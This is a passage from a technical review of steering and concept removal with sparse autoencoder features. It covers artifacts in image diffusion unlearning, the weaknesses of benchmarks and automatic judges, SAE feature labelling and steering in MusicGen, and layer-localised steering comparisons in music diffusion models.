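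To count artifacts, Cassano and colleagues used a small vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-7B, to flag any picture that contained a large blob that didn't match the surrounding style, was mostly one flat colour, or showed a faint silhouette against a flat background. It flagged 2% of pictures from Stable Diffusion and 1% from SDXL Turbo without any intervention, and 43% to 61% with suppression.

Reducing the strength does not solve the problem. In the horse example, strong suppression produced severe artifacts with both SAeUron and SAEmnesia, while weaker suppression left parts of the horse. Discarding the reconstruction error is not the main cause. The methods for G-SAE and the SDXL Turbo SAE keep this error because they only subtract a direction, but nearly all their activations still had abnormal lengths.

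The reference range makes the shift look somewhat worse than it is, because it comes from patches that show the object, which a successful edit should change. A fairer reference would also include background patches, but this difference could not explain activations ten times the usual length. G-SAE produced far more activations of abnormal length than SAeUron but fewer damaged pictures, so it is also unclear how well abnormal activations predict visible damage.

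### Locating the object and copying in other patches

Cassano and colleagues' alternative uses the features only to find the object. At each denoising step, the SAE encodes all the patches and marks those where a feature for the object is above its average. The method then widens the marked area by one patch in every direction, because some information about the object spreads to its neighbours. Finally, it replaces each marked activation with one from a randomly chosen unmarked patch of the same picture:

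$$x'_p = \begin{cases} x_q & \text{if patch } p \text{ is marked},\\ x_p & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where *q* is a random unmarked patch, drawn separately for each *p*. If the object fills the entire picture, there is nothing to copy, and the method uses random noise instead.

The network computed every copied activation at that layer and step, so the values stay in their normal range, although they are now in an unusual place. The method doesn't use the SAE's decoder and has no steering strength to tune.

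| SAE and method | Artifacts | Removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, suppression | 57.0% | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.1% |
| SAeUron, replacement | 16.3% | 85.4% | 81.1% | 86.6% |
| SAEmnesia, suppression | 49.8% | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| SAEmnesia, replacement | 15.5% | 91.4% | 91.9% | 98.0% |
| G-SAE, suppression | 43.1% | 78.1% | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| G-SAE, replacement | 22.5% | 94.0% | 96.1% | 95.9% |
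| SDXL Turbo, suppression | 61.0% | 13.9% | 85.6% | – |
| SDXL Turbo, replacement | 8.0% | 14.4% | 86.1% | – |

Replacement removed slightly fewer objects with SAeUron and SAEmnesia, but it left far fewer artifacts and preserved styles much better. With G-SAE, it also improved removal.

The extra border and the choice of patches to copy both had a large effect. Without the border, replacement guided by SAeUron's features removed only 49.1% of objects, though it kept 98.0% of styles. In a test with SAEmnesia's features, copying random patches removed the object 77.8% of the time, compared with 59.5% for copying the nearest unmarked patch. The nearest patches may still contain traces of the object, which copying would spread back over the area.

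These results suggest that the features are more useful for locating an object than for removing it. This gap has several possible causes and also appears in language models. But the method only needs a mask, and an ordinary segmentation model could provide one for many objects. Cassano and colleagues varied the border and the source of the copied patches but used SAE features for every mask. A comparison with other detectors would show whether the SAE offers any advantage.

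### How the benchmark missed the damage

SAEmnesia already had a high UnlearnCanvas average of 91.5%, the usual measure, even though the automatic judge found artifacts in half of the images. Replacement reduced artifacts by 34 percentage points but raised the average by only 2 points.

The benchmark misses the damage because its removal score counts any picture as a success if the classifier does not recognise the target in it. The score for other objects can't correct for this, since it comes from different pictures. A method that produced a blank picture for every horse prompt and left all other prompts alone would get a perfect removal score without lowering its score for other objects.

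A low rate of recognisable horses also does not prove that the model has lost the concept. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* that a concept's absence from the tested outputs does not establish that it was removed from the model.

Cassano and colleagues added the share of pictures without artifacts as a fourth term in the average, so that damaged pictures would lower the score. SAEmnesia's score fell to 81.2%, compared with 91.4% for replacement. They also measured FID on pictures of objects that should have stayed the same. With SAeUron, using replacement instead of suppression lowered FID from 50.6 to 34.9, so suppression had been degrading pictures of other objects too.

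The tests on nudity had a similar weakness. A version of SAEmnesia that suppressed one feature reduced the number of exposed body parts from 743 to 47, but the judge found artifacts in 98% of the images. Replacement reduced the count further, to 27, and artifacts to 39.7%. The published comparison gives the two methods identical FID and CLIP scores, so these standard quality measures don't reflect the difference in artifacts.

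### The judge missed most of it too

Cassano and colleagues checked the automatic judge against 18 people on a set of 150 pictures. The human figures are majority votes.

| Marked as having artifacts | People | Automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0% | 10.0% |
| SAEmnesia | 90.7% | 39.5% |
| Replacement | 10.0% | 14.0% |

The automatic judge missed more than half of the damage that people saw in SAEmnesia's pictures and flagged damage in a tenth of the untouched ones. Cassano and colleagues conclude that the automatic scores understate the benefit of replacement. If the damage rate from the human ratings applied to the whole benchmark, SAEmnesia's four-part average would be about 71%. The automatic scores may also understate the damage from other suppression methods, but the study has human ratings only for SAEmnesia.

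In a second study, 26 people compared SAEmnesia's pictures with those made by replacement. They made 1,183 judgements on 47 pairs. They had a preference in 927 of these, and chose replacement in 95.5% of those 927. SAEmnesia did better on only two pairs, both showing architecture.

The 95.5% figure excludes ties, most of which were cases where people rated both pictures as bad. There were 231 of these, about a fifth of all judgements, and only 25 where people rated both as good. Replacement is clearly better than SAEmnesia's suppression, but it still often produces a poor picture.

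### Where replacement fails

The improvement varied widely between objects. With SAeUron's features, artifacts fell from 98.0% to 3.9% for birds and from 74.5% to 5.9% for bears. For dogs they fell only from 56.9% to 52.9%, and for humans they stayed at 31.4%. Cassano and colleagues attribute such differences to how well the SAE detects each object. Replacement can't help if the features mark the wrong patches. Humans were also the object that SAeUron removed least successfully in the original tests.

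On SDXL Turbo, replacement had the lowest artifact rate of all, 8%, but it hardly affected the objects, and an edit that does so little can easily avoid artifacts. The removal score was about 14% with either method. That may be an overestimate, because in the same runs the classifier also failed to recognise about 14% of the objects that nobody was trying to remove. We would expect the same scores if neither method removed anything.

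Suppression on SDXL Turbo had the worst results in the study. It damaged 61% of the pictures and still left the object recognisable in 86%. The choice of layer may be partly responsible. Cassano and colleagues intervened in the style block, but most of the features selected in RIEBench for changing objects came from the detail block. Repeating the test in the detail block would show whether the method fails on SDXL Turbo in general or only in the style block.

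## What has been shown in token-by-token music models?

Some SAE features can push MusicGen towards a sound that listeners recognise, but the evidence doesn't show how reliably. Most of the evidence comes from Singh and colleagues, who found thousands of candidate features and steered with about a thousand of them on a single prompt. Researchers who steer MusicGen with dense directions have tested far fewer concepts, but in more depth.

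### From 160,000 clips to 4,697 features

Singh and colleagues fed about 160,000 music clips, most of them ten seconds long, into two sizes of MusicGen and recorded the activations at five layers of each. They used no text prompts, to study how the models represent music rather than how they respond to words. For each layer they trained four TopK SAEs, with K set to 32 or 100 and a dictionary 4 or 32 times as large as the activation.

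A single audio frame is too short to judge by ear, so the researchers ranked clips for each feature by the feature's average value over the whole clip. They kept only features that were active in 1% to 25% of the validation clips, reasoning that rarer features offer too few examples and more common ones are probably too diffuse to interpret.

The 40 dictionaries had about 1.1 million features in total, and 4,697 of them (fewer than one in 200) passed the filter. Of these, 4,527 came from the larger model, including 2,344 from a single SAE on its second layer. The 4,697 features include duplicates. For example, three SAEs trained on layer 36 of the larger model each had a feature for distorted rock.

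The filter favours some kinds of feature over others. It counts a feature as active in a clip if the value is above zero in even one frame, and a ten-second clip has about 500 frames. A feature that switched on at random in one frame out of 1,000 would appear in

$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 39\%$$

of clips, so the filter would discard it. A harpsichord feature can pass easily because harpsichords appear in few clips. A feature for a brief event that occurs in most music, such as a snare hit, probably could not.

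Many of the surviving features match familiar categories, including Baroque harpsichord, taiko drums, rock guitar solos and hardstyle techno. Others respond to patterns with no common name, such as assorted electronic beeps, wavering bell-like tones, or one instrument holding one note. One feature responds to sentimental pop piano with the rigid timing of a MIDI file. Singh and colleagues also list features for clipping, drum rolls and music with rain in the background. They chose and labelled all these examples by hand, so the list shows the variety of features but not how many are this clear.

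### Putting names to the features

Listening to clips for every feature would take too long, so Singh and colleagues labelled the features automatically, using the ten clips on which each feature had the highest average value. They asked Gemini Flash 1.5, a multimodal model, to name what the clips had in common. They also ran the clips through Essentia, a library of audio classifiers that assign genre, mood and instrument tags from fixed lists.

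Eighty people then checked the labels, 40 for each method. For each feature, they heard three clips, picked the best of several candidate labels and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. Average confidence was 3.96 for Essentia and 3.19 for Gemini, or roughly "fairly confident" and "somewhat confident".

The ratings apply to the best of several options, so a typical label may fit less well. The study also didn't show participants labels from unrelated features, so it's unclear how often a wrong label would seem plausible. Essentia's lead could come partly from broad tags such as "electronic", which fits almost any three dance tracks. Gemini's open-ended labels can be more specific, which makes them easier to get wrong.

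CLAP also scored Essentia's tags higher, though its scores agree only weakly with human judgement. When Singh and colleagues used CLAP to compare four versions of Gemini, the oldest scored highest, which surprised them.

A later method, *AR&D* (2026), labels features in audio language models by captioning representative clips and summarising the captions. Finding features that match a given phrase is less reliable. In *Steering dense music retrieval with open-vocabulary concept discovery*, Guinot, Riou and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the embeddings that music search engines use. A common shortcut is to encode a phrase such as "violin" as text and pick the features whose decoder directions are closest to that encoding. These features were often inactive in music with the requested quality, and a classifier that used only them did about as well as guessing.

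Guinot and colleagues did better by looking for a small group of features that together could rebuild the phrase's embedding while staying close to real audio. They also found that usually several features, not just one, stood out for a phrase. Labeling features from audio examples avoids the mismatch between text and sound, but labeling them one at a time can still miss a concept spread over several features.

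The same type of chord can start on any of twelve notes. In *From Isolated Feature to Orbits*, Lin and Xia (2026) used two music-analysis models to train linked SAEs on copies of the same music shifted by a semitone. The links let them follow a feature to its counterpart one semitone higher. Some features linked this way formed rings of twelve, including one ring for major chords. After identifying one or a few features in a ring, they could name the rest from their order.

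### One prompt at full strength

For the steering test, Singh and colleagues used 1,071 features from three middle and late layers of the larger model. They generated a clip from the prompt "Simple melody", then generated it again with the same random seed while adding one feature's direction at a steering strength of 1, the feature's own maximum.

A feature counted as a success if steering increased the clip's CLAP similarity to the feature's top ten examples by any amount. This test doesn't depend on the feature labels, so a wrong label can't affect the result.

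| Layer | SAE with K = 32 | SAE with K = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 44 of 149 (29.5%) | 96 of 408 (23.5%) |
| 36 | 39 of 135 (28.9%) | 46 of 131 (35.1%) |
| 46 | 16 of 71 (22.5%) | 27 of 177 (15.3%) |

At full strength, 268 features (25%) brought the music closer to their own examples. This is a low rate for such a lenient test, since even unrelated changes might raise the similarity about half the time.

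The failures may have happened because the steering was too strong. In real music, a feature might reach its highest value for only a moment, but the test added that value at every step of the clip, which could damage the sound enough to make it less like any real recording. Singh and colleagues tested no strengths between 0 and 1, so some of the 803 failures might have worked at a lower strength.

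Some of the 268 increases could also be due to chance, and this test had no random directions for comparison.

### What ten listeners heard

Singh and colleagues did use random directions in their listening test. Ten people each heard ten sets of clips. Each set had an example of the target sound and three candidates: the original clip, a clip steered with the SAE feature, and a clip steered with a random direction of equal size. Asked which candidate matched the target, the listeners chose the feature-steered clip 66 times out of 100 and each of the other two 17 times.

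Guessing would give about 33 choices each, so the listeners clearly heard some of the target. But the clips came from the 50 most steerable features, fewer than 5% of those tested, so the result shows that some features are steerable without showing that such features are common. Even with these features, a third of the choices were wrong.

The selection may also have favoured the SAE clips over the random ones. The 50 features were chosen because steering with them had produced clips that CLAP rated as close to the target, while the random directions were not screened this way. If the listeners heard the same clips used to choose the features, part of the difference could come from selecting clips that scored well by chance. Using new clips generated from new prompts for the listening test would remove this problem.

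Neither test measured how much of the original melody remained, or whether a text prompt would have worked as well. Research on dense directions in MusicGen offers some evidence on both questions, and on how the effect varies with steering strength.

### Tempo, brightness and genre

In *Activation Patching for Interpretable Steering in Music Generation*, Facchiano, Strano and colleagues (2025) built dense directions for tempo and brightness. They wrote 100 prompts each for fast, slow, bright and dark music with a language model's help. They added the resulting direction at every layer and generation step.

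On 50 new prompts, steering lowered the average tempo from 134.5 beats per minute to 85.9, or raised it to 176.0. The spectral centroid, a measure of how much high-frequency energy a sound has, rose by 20% with the bright direction and fell by 40% with the dark one. Both are measured directly from the audio, which avoids the problems with CLAP.

The effect grew smoothly with steering strength up to about 1.5. Beyond that, the Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD), the audio counterpart of FID, rose sharply and the music developed artifacts. Ten prompts per set were enough to shift brightness clearly, so this approach takes far fewer resources than training an SAE.

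The tempo direction probably also includes mood, because one of the slow prompts is for a calm, soothing acoustic guitar tune and its fast counterpart is for an energetic, uplifting one. Facchiano and colleagues did not test whether the melody or the instruments stayed the same.

In *Genre Controlled Music Generation via Activation Steering* (2025), Joe, Harshith and colleagues compared steering with prompting. They trained a linear classifier to recognise rock, classical, electronic and jazz from the activations of the small MusicGen model, and used the classifier's weights as steering directions. The table shows the average change in CLAP's score for the target genre.

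| Change of genre | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rock to classical | +0.108 | +0.096 |
| Classical to electronic | +0.206 | +0.128 |
| Electronic to jazz | −0.036 | −0.088 |
| Jazz to rock | +0.152 | +0.047 |

Twenty-four listeners also compared pairs of clips and chose the one that blended the two genres better. Trained musicians preferred the steered clip in 74% to 81% of trials, depending on the genres, and other listeners preferred it in 60% to 73%.

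The listening test may have disadvantaged prompting because the published prompts describe only the target genre, while listeners were judging a blend. A preference for steered clips also doesn't prove that steering reached the target. For steering from electronic to jazz, both groups preferred the steered clips even though CLAP's jazz score fell. Joe and colleagues caution that CLAP may respond to tempo or timbre that often accompanies a genre rather than the genre itself.

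*Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines* (2025) uses another dense method to extend this kind of control to notes and chords, and varies the steering strength over time.

### Steering that switches itself off

In a token-by-token model, the effects of a constant push can build up until the music loses coherence. Koo, Wichern and colleagues (2024), in *SMITIN*, addressed this by checking during generation whether the push was still needed. Their method adds an instrument to a piece of music:

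1. Train a small classifier, or probe, on each of the 1,536 attention heads in the large MusicGen model to detect the instrument. The probe's weights serve as the steering direction for that head.
2. While the music is being generated, add these directions at every fifth step, with more weight on heads whose probes are more accurate.
3. Before each intervention, read the 16 most accurate probes. If their median is above a threshold, the instrument is present and steering stops. If the median later falls below the threshold, steering resumes.

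Koo and colleagues tested this by giving MusicGen three seconds of music without the target instrument and letting it continue. The table averages results for drums, bass, guitar and piano. Success is the share of generation steps at which the probes detected the instrument, and similarity measures how closely the continuation resembles the opening.

| Method | Success | Similarity to the opening | FAD |
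|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 7.4% | 0.916 | 0.319 |
| Prompt to add the instrument | 12.8% | 0.900 | 0.350 |
| Constant steering | 49.9% | 0.896 | 0.420 |
| SMITIN | 23.3% | 0.913 | 0.336 |

SMITIN added the instrument more often than the prompt did and stayed closer to the original music. Constant steering succeeded by far the most often, but it moved the music furthest from real recordings.

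Constant steering may work less well than its scores indicate, because the probes that score the results also supply the steering directions. It scored 85.2% for piano, compared with 8.7% for SMITIN, but the rank correlation between probe scores and listeners' judgments was only 0.32 for piano continuations, compared with 0.76 for drums. Listeners gave all the methods similar scores for overall quality, between 3.27 and 3.35 out of 5.

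SMITIN's advantage over prompting also depends on the task. When MusicGen generated music from a text description, SMITIN scored 29.7%, while adding the instrument to the description scored 30.8%. Doubling SMITIN's strength raised its score to 39.5%, with a slightly higher FAD. Adding three instruments at once worked in only 1.2% of pieces with SMITIN and 0.4% with prompting.

### Feedback for sparse features

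The same idea can help with SAEs. *Closing the Loop* (Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues, 2026) steers pitch and note length in the Multitrack Music Transformer, which generates notes rather than audio. The method adds values to the sparse code and then reapplies the TopK rule, which sets the added values to zero if they are too small to rank among the K largest. Steering has no effect until the values are large enough, so a gradual fade-in becomes a sudden jump. Singh and colleagues avoid this by adding the decoder direction straight to the activation.

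Prokopiou and colleagues used a controller that measures the target features at each step and raises the steering strength until the TopK rule keeps them. When steering toward higher pitch, the controller raised the average note by 3.9 semitones at an average strength of 1.15, compared with 3.5 semitones at a fixed strength of 3. When steering toward longer notes, it had a smaller effect than fixed steering and did more damage to harmony and rhythm. The study did not include a listening test.

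### One direction for a whole song

All these methods use the same direction throughout a piece, even when they vary its strength. Yu, Ma and Xia (2026), in *Music Circuit*, found that a model may not represent style with one fixed direction. They studied YuE2, which writes a score before generating the audio tokens. They could identify the style at every position they examined in the score, but the direction that represented it changed from position to position, as did the neurons and attention heads that contributed most to it.

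A fixed direction can still work if it is a suitable average. At each position *p*, Yu and colleagues compared the model's activations with and without a style tag, and called the difference $\Delta a_p$. They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to positions where the tag had a larger effect on the next token:

$$\delta = \frac{\sum_p \mathrm{KL}_p\, \Delta a_p}{\sum_p \mathrm{KL}_p}.$$

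$\mathrm{KL}_p$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the tag changed the model's predicted probabilities at that position. The researchers added this average to a small set of neurons and attention heads throughout the score, and made a similar edit while the model generated audio tokens.

CLAP classified 133 of 150 steered songs as the target style, compared with 113 for a text prompt. Steering a random set of neurons and heads with an equally large push succeeded in 34 songs, about as many as expected from guessing among five styles. The researchers had also used CLAP to filter the songs for their dataset, so it could recognise the five styles well.

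This was a dense method, but the finding could help explain why so many of MusicGen's features failed the steering test. A feature that represents a style in the opening bars may not be the right one to add ten seconds later. One way to test this would be to check when each feature is active in its example clips and steer with it only at those points.

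## What has been shown in music diffusion models?

In music diffusion models, steering with SAE features works about as well as the best alternatives, but the choice of layers seems to matter more than whether the directions are sparse or dense. Nearly all the evidence comes from TADA (Staniszewski and colleagues, first posted in February 2026). TADA located musical concepts in three generators: Ace-Step and Stable Audio Open, which are transformers with 24 cross-attention layers each, and AudioLDM2, a U-Net with 64. It then compared steering methods on Ace-Step, using nine concepts and 100 test prompts.

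### Changing the prompt for one layer

To find where a concept enters the music, Staniszewski and colleagues used activation patching, which copies part of one run of a model into another. They took up to 256 captions per concept from MusicCaps, a dataset of music clips with written descriptions, and had GPT-4 swap the concept for an alternative. For example, "A violin plays a droning melody" became a trumpet playing the same melody. For each pair they took three steps:

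1. Generate music from the violin prompt and save the keys and values that every cross-attention layer computes from the text.
2. Generate music from the trumpet prompt, but give one layer the saved violin keys and values.
3. Measure how closely the result matches the word "violin".

In the second run, one layer therefore reads the violin prompt while all the others read the trumpet prompt. Let $s_0$ be the similarity to "violin" when every layer reads the trumpet prompt, $s_{\mathrm{all}}$ the similarity when every layer reads the violin prompt, and $s_l$ the similarity when only layer *l* does. The impact of layer *l* on concept *c* is

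$$I(l,c) = \frac{s_l - s_0}{s_{\mathrm{all}} - s_0}.$$

If the three similarities are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.20, the impact is 0.5, so changing the prompt for that one layer has half the effect of changing it for every layer.

A few layers had most of the impact in each model. The table gives averages over all the concepts.

| Model | Layers with an average impact of at least 0.10 | All other layers |
|---|---|---|
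| Ace-Step | 7 (0.29), 8 (0.49) | 0.09 or less |
| Stable Audio Open | 12 (0.22), 13 (0.51), 14 (0.12) | below 0.10 |
| AudioLDM2 | 45 (0.33), 46 (0.15), 51 (0.36) | below 0.09 |

Staniszewski and colleagues call these layers a semantic bottleneck. They describe the one in AudioLDM2 as running from layer 45 to 51, although the layers between 46 and 51 fall below the cutoff. (The first version of the study numbers the Ace-Step layers 6 and 7, apparently because it counts from zero.)

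In Ace-Step, the same two layers pass at any cutoff from 0.10 to 0.20, and 34 prompt pairs per concept are enough to find them. Even with that few pairs, the search requires generating 70,720 clips, which takes about 33 hours on one graphics card. In Stable Audio Open, the selected layers depend more on the cutoff, and lowering it to 0.05 adds layers 5, 6 and 19.

### What the other layers can do

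Patching identifies the layers where the model picks up a concept from the prompt. To test whether these are also the best layers to steer, Staniszewski and colleagues compared adding dense directions in the selected layers, in all layers, and in all layers except the selected ones. The table shows the area under the curve of target gain against preservation, averaged over piano, tempo, mood and female vocals. The first number in each cell uses MuQ to measure the gain, and the second uses CLAP. Scores are comparable only within a row because the limit on distortion differs between models.

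| Model | Selected layers | All layers | All except the selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ace-Step | 0.083 / 0.061 | 0.055 / 0.051 | 0.021 / 0.027 |
| Stable Audio Open | 0.334 / 0.195 | 0.310 / 0.175 | 0.158 / 0.094 |
| AudioLDM2 | 0.406 / 0.236 | 0.149 / 0.071 | 0.031 / −0.011 |

The bottleneck is clearest in AudioLDM2, where steering had almost no effect when it left out the selected layers. In Stable Audio Open, steering the other layers had about half the effect of steering the selected ones, and steering every layer worked nearly as well as steering three layers.

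Averaging also hides differences between concepts. For mood in Ace-Step, the CLAP score was 0.046 with the two selected layers and 0.044 with the other 22, which is little evidence of a bottleneck. The MuQ scores differed more, at 0.049 and 0.036.

Steering only some of the layers helps mainly by preserving the rest of the music. In the first version of the study, steering all the layers of Ace-Step changed vocal gender more than steering two of them, moving CLAP similarity by 0.244 instead of 0.174. But the average LPAPS distance from the original was also higher, at 3.33 instead of 2.53.

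Other researchers have found useful directions outside these layers. *Probing-Based Test-Time Steering of Music Diffusion Transformers* describes dense directions for instruments, vocals and genre in Stable Audio Open that worked best in early layers rather than in layers 12 to 14. In *Mood Vectors in Audio Diffusion*, Camporese distinguished happy from sad prompts in all 24 layers of the newer Stable Audio 3, with the highest accuracy, 88.3%, in layer 11.

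These results don't necessarily conflict with TADA. Patching the keys and values tests only the route by which text enters, and Staniszewski and colleagues did not study the models' other layers or the activations that pass between them. A direction added to those activations early in the network has more layers left to act on it. *Pitch-class Steering for Diffusion-based Music Generation via Latent-space Probes* (2026) avoids choosing a layer by training a classifier on Stable Audio Open's compressed audio and using it to guide the denoising towards particular notes.

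### Adding up features

Staniszewski and colleagues trained one SAE on each of Ace-Step's two selected layers. The first has 5,120 features with K = 32, and the second has 10,240 with K = 64. The SAEs left 22% and 24% of the variance unexplained, respectively.

The SAE vector for a concept is the equally weighted sum of the decoder directions of the features with the highest TF-IDF scores. Weighting the features by their average activity instead, with the weights rescaled to the same total, gave the same overall score on the tuning prompts.

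The method uses a separate vector for each of the 30 denoising steps. Each layer has one dictionary for all the steps, so its vectors can differ between steps only in which features they include. Subtracting a concept's vector generally suppressed the concept better than adding a vector built from the features of its opposite, which for mood was sad music.

### Concept Sliders and FreeSliders

The strongest rival that changes the weights is *Concept Sliders* (2023), a method from image generation. It trains a small change to the model's weights, Δθ, so that a neutral prompt produces the effect of a contrast between two other prompts:

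$$\epsilon_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(x_t, p_0) \approx \epsilon_\theta(x_t, p_0) + \eta\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, p_+) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, p_-)\big].$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction with its original weights θ, $x_t$ is the noisy latent at step *t*, $p_0$ is the neutral prompt, and η sets how far training exaggerates the contrast. For tempo, $p_+$ describes a fast song and $p_-$ a slow one. The weight change Δθ takes little storage because each layer's part is the product of two narrow matrices. Multiplying Δθ by a positive or negative number turns the concept up or down.

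*FreeSliders* (Ezra, Zisling and colleagues, 2025) avoids training a slider by calculating the right-hand side of the formula during generation. This takes three predictions per step, one for each prompt. In the paper's measurements, FreeSliders took 9.5 seconds per sample and a trained slider took 6.5 seconds, after 22 minutes of training.

Ezra and colleagues tested FreeSliders and Concept Sliders on Stable Audio Open with ten sounds, only two of which were musical: the pitch of a choir and the type of a solo guitar. The others included a cat, a car engine and rain. FreeSliders scored 2.58 and Concept Sliders 2.20 on an overall measure that combines concept range, preservation and smoothness. These scores rely on an extra procedure that chooses the range and spacing of the strengths for each concept. With a fixed range from −3 to 3, the scores were 1.83 and 1.82, so FreeSliders had a clear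 lead only with that procedure.

### The benchmark on Ace-Step

The nine concepts in TADA's benchmark are piano, violin, guitar type, mood, tempo, vocal gender, rap or singing, jazz or rock, and classical or electronic music. Staniszewski and colleagues steered 30-second clips in both directions for each concept. The AUSteer method in the table picks individual neurons that change consistently with the concept, and prompt switching replaces the original prompt partway through denoising.

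| Method | Layers | MuQ | CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE vector | 7 and 8 | 0.118 | 0.070 |
| Dense direction | 7 and 8 | 0.104 | 0.065 |
| AUSteer | 7 and 8 | 0.096 | 0.063 |
| Concept Sliders | all | 0.086 | 0.067 |
| Prompt switching | all | 0.084 | 0.049 |
| FreeSliders | all | 0.079 | 0.049 |
| Dense direction | all | 0.075 | 0.046 |

The SAE vector has the highest average on both measures, but the error ranges overlap. With MuQ, the SAE vector is ahead of the localised dense direction by less than the standard error, which is about 0.02 for each. With CLAP, it is only 0.003 ahead of Concept Sliders, and the standard errors are about 0.01.

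These errors mostly reflect how much the concepts differ. Jazz is easy and mood is hard for nearly every method, which widens all the ranges but provides little evidence about which method is better. Comparing the methods concept by concept removes most of that variation. The SAE vector beat the localised dense direction on seven of the nine concepts with MuQ but only five with CLAP. It beat Concept Sliders on seven with MuQ and six with CLAP. The MuQ results therefore make a small advantage over the dense direction plausible, but the CLAP results give hardly any evidence for one.

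Staniszewski and colleagues also followed Ezra and colleagues in measuring smoothness, which is how evenly the concept changes from one strength to the next. Concept Sliders scored slightly better than the SAE vector, especially with CLAP.

### Sparse features or the right layers?

Applying the dense direction only in layers 7 and 8, instead of in all 24 layers, raised its MuQ score by 0.029 and its CLAP score by 0.019. Replacing it with the SAE vector in the same two layers added only another 0.014 to MuQ and 0.005 to CLAP. The choice of layers therefore accounts for most of the improvement over ordinary dense steering. The researchers trained SAEs only for those two layers, so there is no score for SAE steering across all 24.

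Limiting a method to two layers does not always improve it. Doing so reduced the MuQ score of Concept Sliders from 0.086 to 0.068, perhaps because a method that trains weights in every layer depends on the changes in all of them working together. It had almost no effect on FreeSliders.

The SAE's remaining lead could also come partly from tuning. Staniszewski and colleagues chose the best of 36 combinations of feature counts for each concept, but did not tune the dense direction in a comparable way. They used separate prompts to choose the combinations, so they did not fit the vectors to the test set.

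The feature counts also affect the steering strength in each layer. If decoder directions have length one and are nearly at right angles, the sum of *k* of them has a length of about $\sqrt{k}$. The mood vector, with 500 features in layer 7 and 10 in layer 8, would therefore be about seven times as long in layer 7 as in layer 8. The dense direction has length one in both. Tuning the dense method's strength separately for each layer would show whether the SAE's advantage comes from its features or from a better balance between the layers.

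Results from AUSteer also suggest that the location matters. Without a layer restriction, AUSteer selects the neurons that respond most consistently to the concept from any layer. For piano, only 2.4% of these neurons came from layers 7 and 8, while 59% came from layer 22. The MuQ score for piano was 0.049, compared with 0.102 when selection was restricted to layers 7 and 8. The unrestricted version did better for tempo and guitar type, where about half or more of the neurons came from those two layers anyway.

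### Which concepts respond

The SAE vector's advantage varies a lot between concepts. The table compares the SAE vector with the dense direction in the same two layers, averaging the two directions of each concept.

| Concept | SAE: MuQ | Dense: MuQ | SAE: CLAP | Dense: CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piano | 0.140 | 0.107 | 0.057 | 0.053 |
| Violin | 0.130 | 0.108 | 0.043 | 0.052 |
| Guitar type | 0.137 | 0.090 | 0.061 | 0.036 |
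| Mood | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
| Tempo | 0.110 | 0.105 | 0.018 | 0.025 |
| Vocal gender | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.095 | 0.101 |
| Rap or singing | 0.110 | 0.091 | 0.037 | 0.034 |
| Jazz or rock | 0.222 | 0.206 | 0.137 | 0.115 |
| Classical or electronic | 0.137 | 0.165 | 0.118 | 0.100 |

The SAE's clearest advantage is on guitar type, where it has a large lead on both measures. For mood, the dense direction is slightly ahead on both. The two measures give conflicting results for violin, tempo, vocal gender and classical music, which is a reason to be cautious about any single row.

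Adding a concept was usually easier than suppressing it. The SAE vector scored 0.196 with MuQ for adding piano and 0.084 for removing it. Some of this gap is probably because many test prompts describe music with little or no piano to remove.

For concepts with two named ends, such as acoustic and electric guitar, the scores for the negative direction are also hard to interpret. The benchmark measures guitar type by similarity to "a song with acoustic guitar", so steering towards electric guitar counts as successful whenever that similarity falls, even if no electric guitar appears. Similarly, a piece that loses its singer could count as having moved towards a male voice. The scores for adding piano, violin or jazz are easier to interpret.

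For a change as broad as genre, a new prompt can still work better than an SAE vector. Switching the prompt scored 0.363 with MuQ for adding jazz and 0.239 for adding classical music, compared with 0.318 and 0.179 for the SAE vector. Prompt switching did badly at removing instruments, scoring 0.004 for piano. The "no piano" prompts just didn't mention piano, so switching to them changed little or nothing in the prompt.

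Camporese's experiment suggests why mood is difficult to steer. His dense direction for Stable Audio 3, made from 50 pairs of happy and sad prompts, also controlled energy. Adding it made the music busier, and subtracting it made the music slower and sparser. At an extreme negative strength, some pieces faded out as if ending. CLAP's mood scores tracked steering strength closely for jazz (rank correlation 0.95) but poorly for techno (0.30). Camporese thinks CLAP scores techno as happy by default, which would hide a real change.

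### What the listeners did

Listeners rated the localised dense direction slightly above the SAE vector, 3.32 to 3.22 on a scale of 1 to 5. They were rating how well the music took on the concept without sounding unnatural or losing its identity. Each trial presented seven versions of a piece, with a slider for changing the steering strength while the music played. One version always used the SAE vector, and the other six came from three randomly chosen methods, each in an all-layer and a two-layer version.

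The 32 listeners rated 1,279 samples, but only seven finished all 15 trials. By design, about 180 of these samples used the SAE vector and about 90 used the localised dense direction. If ratings varied by around one point, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.13, so the study can't show which method is better.

Musical experience may have affected the ratings. People who rated their own musical skill at 3 or more out of 5 gave the localised dense direction 3.40 and the SAE vector 3.17, while the rest gave them 3.23 and 3.27. The more skilled listeners gave FreeSliders 2.71, and the less skilled gave it 3.38. Staniszewski and colleagues suggest that trained listeners notice artifacts that others miss. But the groups are small, and most of the people they call "trained musicians" rated their own skill at exactly 3.

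The listening study covered piano, vocal gender and tempo. It did not include Concept Sliders, the closest competitor on CLAP, so listeners have not compared the SAE vector with that method. The project page has audio examples of the three concepts at different strengths.

### Several concepts in one song

A musician may want more than one change, such as adding a piano and slowing the song down. Staniszewski and colleagues tested such combinations by adding the concepts' vectors, reversing the sign for any concept they wanted to reduce. They tried five pairs and four triples of concepts, and scored each combination by averaging the gains for its concepts.

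With MuQ, the SAE vector was best in five of the nine combinations, including piano with violin and jazz with a slower tempo. The localised dense direction was best in three and AUSteer in one. With CLAP, the SAE vector was clearly best in only three combinations and tied for best, to three decimal places, in a fourth (piano with violin and jazz).

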